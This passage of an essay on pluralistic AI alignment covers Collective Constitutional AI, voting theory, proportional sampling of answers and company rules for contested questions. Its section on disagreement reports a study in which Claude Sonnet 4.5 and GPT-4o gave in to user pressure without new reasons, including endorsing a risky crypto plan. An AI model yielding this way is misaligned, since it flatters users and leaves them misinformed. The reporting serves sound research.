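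Users could choose the population themselves. A student who asks what "people" think about abortion could specify Poland, Catholics or doctors, and if they didn't, a good assistant would say which population it had used. Laukkonen and colleagues also want users and communities to set the goals a system pursues for them, because a developer who decides what is good for people can easily become paternalistic. Letting users choose works for information and personal advice, but not for the kidney case, where one person's choice decides what happens to another. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* draws on Kasirzadeh (2024), which treats who has the authority to choose, and in which contexts, as part of the problem alongside the values themselves.

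User control also has to work in practice. Wu and Bodhwani argue that matching survey answers can't show whether people can find other views, steer a system predictably or correct its mistaken assumptions about them. They recommend studying real interactions, citing *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research* (Poole-Dayan and colleagues, July 2026).

### A constitution written by the public

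Public processes try to give the decision to a representative group. The best-documented example is Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares two replies against written principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ratings used in RLHF. Anthropic's staff had written the original principles. Huang and colleagues replaced them as follows:

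1. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements about how an AI should behave, and could then add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles.
3. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
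4. The researchers ranked the statements by agreement across both groups and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on them.

The ranking used a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

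Here, s is a statement and the product runs over the opinion groups g. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and is narrowly rejected, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74 and is accepted. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so the rejected statement has slightly more support overall if the larger group is at 90%.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The score does prevent the larger group from outvoting the smaller. A product of two rates can't exceed the smaller one, so every statement that passed had at least 72% estimated agreement in both groups. But it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group rejects a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.81 and passes. The result also depends on the number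 of groups. A statement with 90% agreement in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, so it would have failed the same cut-off if the same participants had been divided into four groups.

The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the comparison model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well at mathematics and language understanding. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

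On OpinionQA, the model with the public's principles matched American opinion 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the comparison model did, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it refused to give an opinion more often, which probably followed from the principles about impartiality. So a roughly representative group of Americans chose rules that made a model less representative of American opinion. The difference is small and comes from one pair of models, but it shows that asking people how an assistant should behave and copying their opinions are separate ways of giving the public a say.

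### Rules for combining votes

A public process also needs a rule for turning votes into a result, and reasonable rules disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins a Borda count that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head contests, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. The same votes therefore produce a different winner under each rule.

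Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule must make one person a dictator if it turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Practical voting rules give up the last condition. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a related impossibility result for choosing alignment targets through democratic representation, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that applies this kind of analysis to training from human feedback.

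Reporting an answer distribution avoids the theorem, because it doesn't require a collective ranking. In the example, 8 people put A first, 9 put B first and 6 put C first, and a model can report this. The difficulty returns when someone has to act on those figures, or when people disagree about which reference population to choose. Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to pick participants, including random selection as in a citizens' assembly, elections of representatives, and "liquid democracy", in which people can pass their vote to someone they trust.

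All of these take time that most people don't have. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part for them. An agent interviews a person about a topic, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents, while another model drafts a policy after each round. In the main trial, 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget between four priorities. They preferred this process to giving their views to a single AI that decided alone, but most would rather have joined the discussion themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

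The team also ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, and compared each person's preferred budget with the group's final one. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more than those running on four other models. Although everyone had one agent, as everyone has one vote in an election, people who knew how to instruct an agent or could get a better one counted for more. A public body that used such a system would therefore need to fix the message length, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. It would also have to find a way to stop people gaining influence by telling their agents not to compromise.

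## Should the popularity of an opinion decide what an assistant says?

A developer can want a model to know that 55% of a country holds some view without wanting it to express that view in 55% of its conversations. The stronger claim, that an assistant should give each answer as often as the reference population would, follows from reading distributional pluralism literally as a rule for sampling answers. Few people defend this for everyday chatbots, but a company that trained a model on survey shares and released it as an assistant would get this behaviour even if it didn't intend to.

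### From describing opinion to giving advice

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to move their father, who has dementia, into a care home. Suppose also that 55% of adults in their country think children should look after a parent at home, and 45% think a good care home is just as acceptable. An assistant that knows these figures can warn the user that some relatives will probably disapprove, and add that many families would make the same choice.

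An assistant that gave advice in proportion to each opinion's popularity would tell 55% of such users to keep their father at home and 45% to choose the care home. The advice would not depend on the user's job, their father's condition or what he wants. The assistant could give reasons for its advice, but on another random draw it would have given equally confident reasons for the opposite.

A larger majority wouldn't solve this, because popular belief doesn't settle a moral question. In 1959, about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum rejected giving women the vote in national elections. A model that matched those voters would have opposed women's suffrage in about two out of three conversations.

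Popularity can be evidence on questions with a correct answer. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) covers people who judge a yes-or-no question independently. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is a reason for an assistant to give the majority's answer with confidence, because matching the distribution of people's answers would mean giving the minority's answer, which is almost certainly wrong, in about 40% of conversations. But if each person has a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because a common myth has misled them, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

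### Why sampling satisfies fewer people

If 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B, and the assistant can't tell them apart, it will satisfy more of them by always giving A:

| | Always A | A 60% of the time | A half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want A and get it | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Users who want B and get it | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| All users who get the answer they want | 60% | 52% | 50% |

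The 52% is 0.6² + 0.4², as it was for guessing individuals' answers in proportion. More generally, if a share p of users want A and the assistant gives A with probability q, the share it satisfies is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

When p is above one half, the share of people satisfied rises with q, so the best choice is q = 1. With more than two answers, proportional sampling satisfies a share Σ p(i)², which is never larger than the largest p(i). Psychologists call proportional sampling "probability matching". People often do it in guessing games, although they would win more by always guessing the more common outcome.

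The calculation counts every satisfied user equally. If getting the right answer matters three times as much to users who want B, always giving B produces an average benefit of 1.2 per user, compared with 0.6 for always giving A and 0.84 for sampling. Sampling still can't beat the better fixed answer, because its benefit is a weighted average of the benefits of the two fixed answers. Someone who cares most about the worse-served group should prefer giving each answer half the time, so that both groups have a 50% chance of getting the answer they want.

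There is one measure on which proportional sampling comes out best, which is the product of all users' chances of getting the answer they want. Maximising that product means maximising

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = p. This is the cross-entropy loss from training on survey shares, with the sign reversed. It expresses a reasonable idea of fairness, in which no group's chance may fall to zero and larger groups count for more. That idea suits something scarce that people have to share. Advice isn't scarce, and an assistant can often just ask what matters to the user. If it then identifies the wanted answer more than 60% of the time, it does better than always giving A.

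Sampling also produces contradictory advice. A user who asks the same question in two conversations would get opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models already often give confident but inconsistent advice. A developer could draw once per user and store the result, so that each user got the same answer every time. But two sisters deciding about the same father could still get opposite advice.

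### Popular errors and unpopular views

If 20% of a population wrongly believes that a vaccine causes infertility, a model that gives each answer in proportion to how many people hold it will repeat the claim in 200,000 of every million conversations on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that common opinions come up often even when they are harmful.

A consensus answer isn't always safer than a sampled one. If 60% of people held a false medical belief, an assistant that always gave the majority view would repeat it every time. An assistant that sampled from the population's answers would repeat it less often, but would also sometimes repeat errors that only a minority believe. An assistant that relies on medical evidence avoids both problems.

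An assistant that samples one answer in proportion to its popularity would rarely give an unpopular view. A view that 2% of people hold would appear in one conversation in 50, so a user would need about 35 separate conversations for an even chance of hearing it. Most people ask once, so for them sampling is nearly the same as leaving the view out. A reply that sets out several positions could include it every time. Leaving it out matters most when the 2% are the people a policy harms, or know something that others have missed.

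Counting everyone equally can also hide harm to a minority. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider a system trained on annotators' pooled judgments of harmful content. If most of the annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, the system will almost certainly do harm. One remedy is to choose annotators from the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the effects. When people seriously disagree, a developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Both remedies deliberately give some people's judgments more weight than their share of the population.

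### Random dictatorship

The best argument for sampling comes from voting theory. Proportional sampling in effect lets one randomly chosen person decide, which economists call random dictatorship. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that it is the only kind of rule that meets these conditions:

1. There are at least three options, and people may rank them in any order, without ties.
2. The rule looks only at these rankings and gives each option a probability of winning.
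3. Nobody can get a better expected result by submitting a false ranking, whatever other people submit and however strongly anyone feels. This makes the rule strategy-proof.
4. The rule never selects an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. This is the efficiency condition.

Under these conditions, each person must have a fixed chance of being the one whose first choice wins. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, those chances are equal, so each option's probability is its share of first choices. Distributional pluralism requires the same probabilities, if a person's answer to a question is their first choice.

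Under random dictatorship, raters gain nothing by misreporting their rankings, whereas in the earlier Borda count example they could help their favourite that way. A rater's ranking matters only if the draw picks that rater, and then their first choice wins, so they should name their real favourite. Random dictatorship also protects permanent minorities, because a group of 40% that lost every majority vote would win about 40 of 100 random draws.

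These are real advantages, but Gibbard's conditions don't fit a chat assistant well. With only two options, majority rule is also strategy-proof and efficient, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer sampling in the 60/40 example.

Gibbard's efficiency condition is also weak. Suppose half of a city's residents want to expand car-free streets broadly and the other half want to keep current access. Everyone rates their first choice 100, the other side's first choice 0, and expansion with exemptions 90. Random dictatorship never picks exemptions, because nobody puts them first. The draw gives each resident an average of 50, while the compromise would give everyone a certain 90. The draw still meets this condition, because no option is better for everyone than either extreme.

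Strategy-proofness matters less when people have no reason to lie. People answering a Pew survey don't expect their answers to change what a chatbot says. That could change if developers began using polls to set assistants' opinions, since campaigners would then have a motive to influence the results. Random dictatorship would remove the benefit of lying about one's ranking, but it wouldn't stop a campaign from filling an online poll with its supporters.

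Gibbard's theorem fits assistants poorly mainly because it is about making one decision for a whole group. A club can sensibly draw lots to choose where to hold its annual dinner, because everyone has to go to the same place. An assistant talks to people separately. It can give them different answers, ask questions first or describe several options in one reply, so it rarely needs to pick one winner at random.

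### Limiting where the shares apply

Supporters of matching have three replies to these objections.

A developer can have the model sample only from reasonable answers, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. But their definition allows significant public support to make an answer reasonable, so the developer needs another test, such as evidence or harm, to exclude a popular vaccine myth. Evidence good enough to exclude the worst answers can often help to choose among the rest, and it is hard to see why popularity should decide between them instead.

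Pluralism is compatible with limits on the range of answers an assistant gives. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) places value pluralism between absolutism, which allows only one correct set of values, and relativism. It warns that strict relativism can fuel hate speech and climate denial. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly hold that avoiding paternalism doesn't require satisfying every preference, however inappropriate.

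The model can also report the shares instead of sampling from them. Users can check or ignore a claim such as "In a 2026 survey, 55% of adults preferred care at home." Every user gets the same information, including minority views. This is the strongest of the three replies, but the figures can mislead when the question is factual. If 35% of the public rejects a finding that nearly all specialists accept, a reply that gives only the 35% makes the finding look more doubtful than it is. Omitting the percentages and giving both sides equal space, which researchers call false balance, would be worse. The reply should give the evidence first and report public opinion separately.

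Percentages also give little help to the person whose father is sick. That person mainly needs to know about the father's care, its cost and what he would want.

Finally, developers can limit sampling to research, where answers are meant to vary. This is difficult when the same model is used for both research and assistance, which is another argument for a separate survey model that an assistant can consult. An assistant could still sample when a user asks for a range of answers, such as the reactions of ten typical voters to a speech.

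### Standards for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects preferences as the target of alignment. Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should align a system with standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For example, we judge an accountant by the standards of accounting, and a client's wish for a lower tax bill doesn't change those standards.

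They suggest four features of a general-purpose assistant's role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard because the options aren't easily comparable, it helps the person make an informed choice while staying agnostic about which option is best. It respects the person's deeper values, which may conflict with an immediate request. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

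On this view, people's stated preferences are information about what matters, and how to interpret them depends on the question people answered. In one of the paper's examples, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be good evidence about enjoyment, but they aren't judgments about whether the company should release the model. Copyright holders might reasonably have a veto, even if they are a tiny share of the population.

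This explains the case of the sick father better than proportional sampling does. Under the standards of the role, the assistant should find out about his situation and leave the decision to the family, however national opinion is divided. But those standards don't settle how strongly an assistant should warn against a choice that seems clearly bad. People also disagree about what makes a good assistant, and Tan, Carroll and colleagues leave the final answer to society. That brings back the problem of whom to include, this time in deciding how an assistant should behave. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI favoured impartiality.

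### Disagreement within a conversation

A model can match the distribution of opinions in a population exactly while agreeing with every user. If 60% of users say they hold view A and 40% say they hold view B, an assistant that agrees with everyone will give answers that split 60/40, but it will never give any user a reason to reconsider.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka make this argument in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They accept that matching and coverage are worth measuring, but they locate pluralism mainly in how an assistant handles disagreement with the person it is talking to. They ask for three behaviours:

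- **Scoping:** the assistant makes clear that a view is one of several, in terms specific to the topic.
- **Signalling:** it points out when the user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views.
- **Repair:** if it changes its position, it does so because of new evidence or a new argument, and not because the user is annoyed.

In one illustration, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The assistant warns that the money might not be there in an emergency. The user calls it too cautious and tells it to confirm the plan, and it does. Its replies include both "be careful" and "go ahead", so it would pass a test that only checked whether it had covered both views.

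The team tested this with 198 two-turn conversations about health, money, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. In the second turn, the user always insisted or complained without offering any new argument. Three independent annotators coded Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to all 198 prompts and GPT-4o's replies to 100 of them:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
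| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Changes of position based on reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |

Claude marked its view as partial in 24.7% of first replies and 11.6% of second replies. Both models did best on disputed facts, where they sometimes stood by the evidence, and worst on relationships and work.

The result is plausible, but the exact rates are hard to interpret. A third of the prompts contained claims that were broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view wasn't always a mistake. The annotators also coded unclear cases as giving in, so the reported share of reasoned changes is probably too low, although the paper treats it as an upper bound.

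The team's overall measure, the Pluralistic Repair Score, has a more serious problem, because the reported average doesn't fit the formula. For each reply under pressure, the formula multiplies scoping (0 or 1), signalling (0 or 1) and the quality of the repair (0 to 1), so the average can't exceed the share of second replies with scoping. That share is 0.116 for Claude, but the paper reports an average of 0.21. The team must have calculated the score differently, so the separate rates are safer to use. Newer models may also behave differently.

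The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. To surface disagreement, an assistant has to know which other views are reasonable and what supports them. Knowing how common they are can help it judge which ones the user is most likely to meet. But the user with the emergency fund needs to hear about the risk even if 90% of people would make the same bet.

Deciding whether a change is "based on reasons" also requires a standard for what counts as a reason. A strict annotator might count only published research, while another might accept personal experience or moral intuition. The team suggests reporting how the scores vary with the standard, which would at least make the choice of standard visible.

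### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

AI companies publish rules for what their assistants should do with contested questions. OpenAI (2025) calls its rules the Model Spec, and the October 2025 version covers these questions in detail. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The two lead to similar behaviour by default:

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
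|---|---|---|
| Questions with clear evidence | Emphasise the best-supported position | State the answer plainly, even if it is unwelcome |
| Contested moral or political questions | Usually give context and several perspectives without taking a stance | Give balanced information and generally don't volunteer an opinion |
| A request for the model's own view | It may say it has no opinion and offer to describe the main ones | It may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one |
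| Who can change the default | Users and developers | Businesses that build on Claude, within limits |

Neither company asks its model to express opinions in proportion to their popularity. One example in OpenAI's rules does involve a random choice. A user claims that they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side in a debate, and the approved reply is that it is flipping an imaginary coin. The user knows that the answer is random, and nothing suggests that the coin is weighted by public opinion.

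Popularity has a smaller role in OpenAI's rules. The 2025 version instructs the model to give each position attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Unlike sampling, this shows every user all the significant positions and varies only the space each one gets. It also helps prevent false balance when acceptance and evidence agree. When many people accept a poorly supported claim, the two criteria conflict, and the instruction doesn't rank them. A separate instruction to rely on evidence settles the conflict for plainly factual questions, but it is less help on topics like drug policy, where facts and values are mixed.

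An earlier version of the Spec drew a similar objection. A reader's comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* discusses the worry that popular opinion would decide both what gets attention and what counts as true. The reader wants models to distinguish facts from values much more clearly, instead of vaguely presenting both sides.

OpenAI also sets limits that don't depend on opinion. Its model should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it shouldn't pretend that a question is difficult when there is no serious opposing view. Anthropic reaches a similar position by considering why people disagree. Its model should hold back its opinion mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Having many people on each side isn't enough, since they may be misinformed.

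OpenAI revised its rules for model behaviour on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains the default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like. The rules therefore don't allow an assistant to agree with everybody, though OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully follow them.

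Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules should be easier for outsiders to check, while character might help more with questions nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz also criticises many of OpenAI's new examples because their answers are obvious, so a model learns little from them about hard cases.

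Public opinion can influence these rules without dictating the answers. OpenAI compared people's rankings with those of a model applying the Spec, and found that the two largely agreed when the model was GPT-5. OpenAI cautions that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may not come from the rules.

Both companies let businesses change the default. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model gives a user that view as its own. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI doesn't allow outside customisation to bias ChatGPT itself in ways that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, but in other companies' products, the developer can choose which opinion a user hears, regardless of how many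 people share it.
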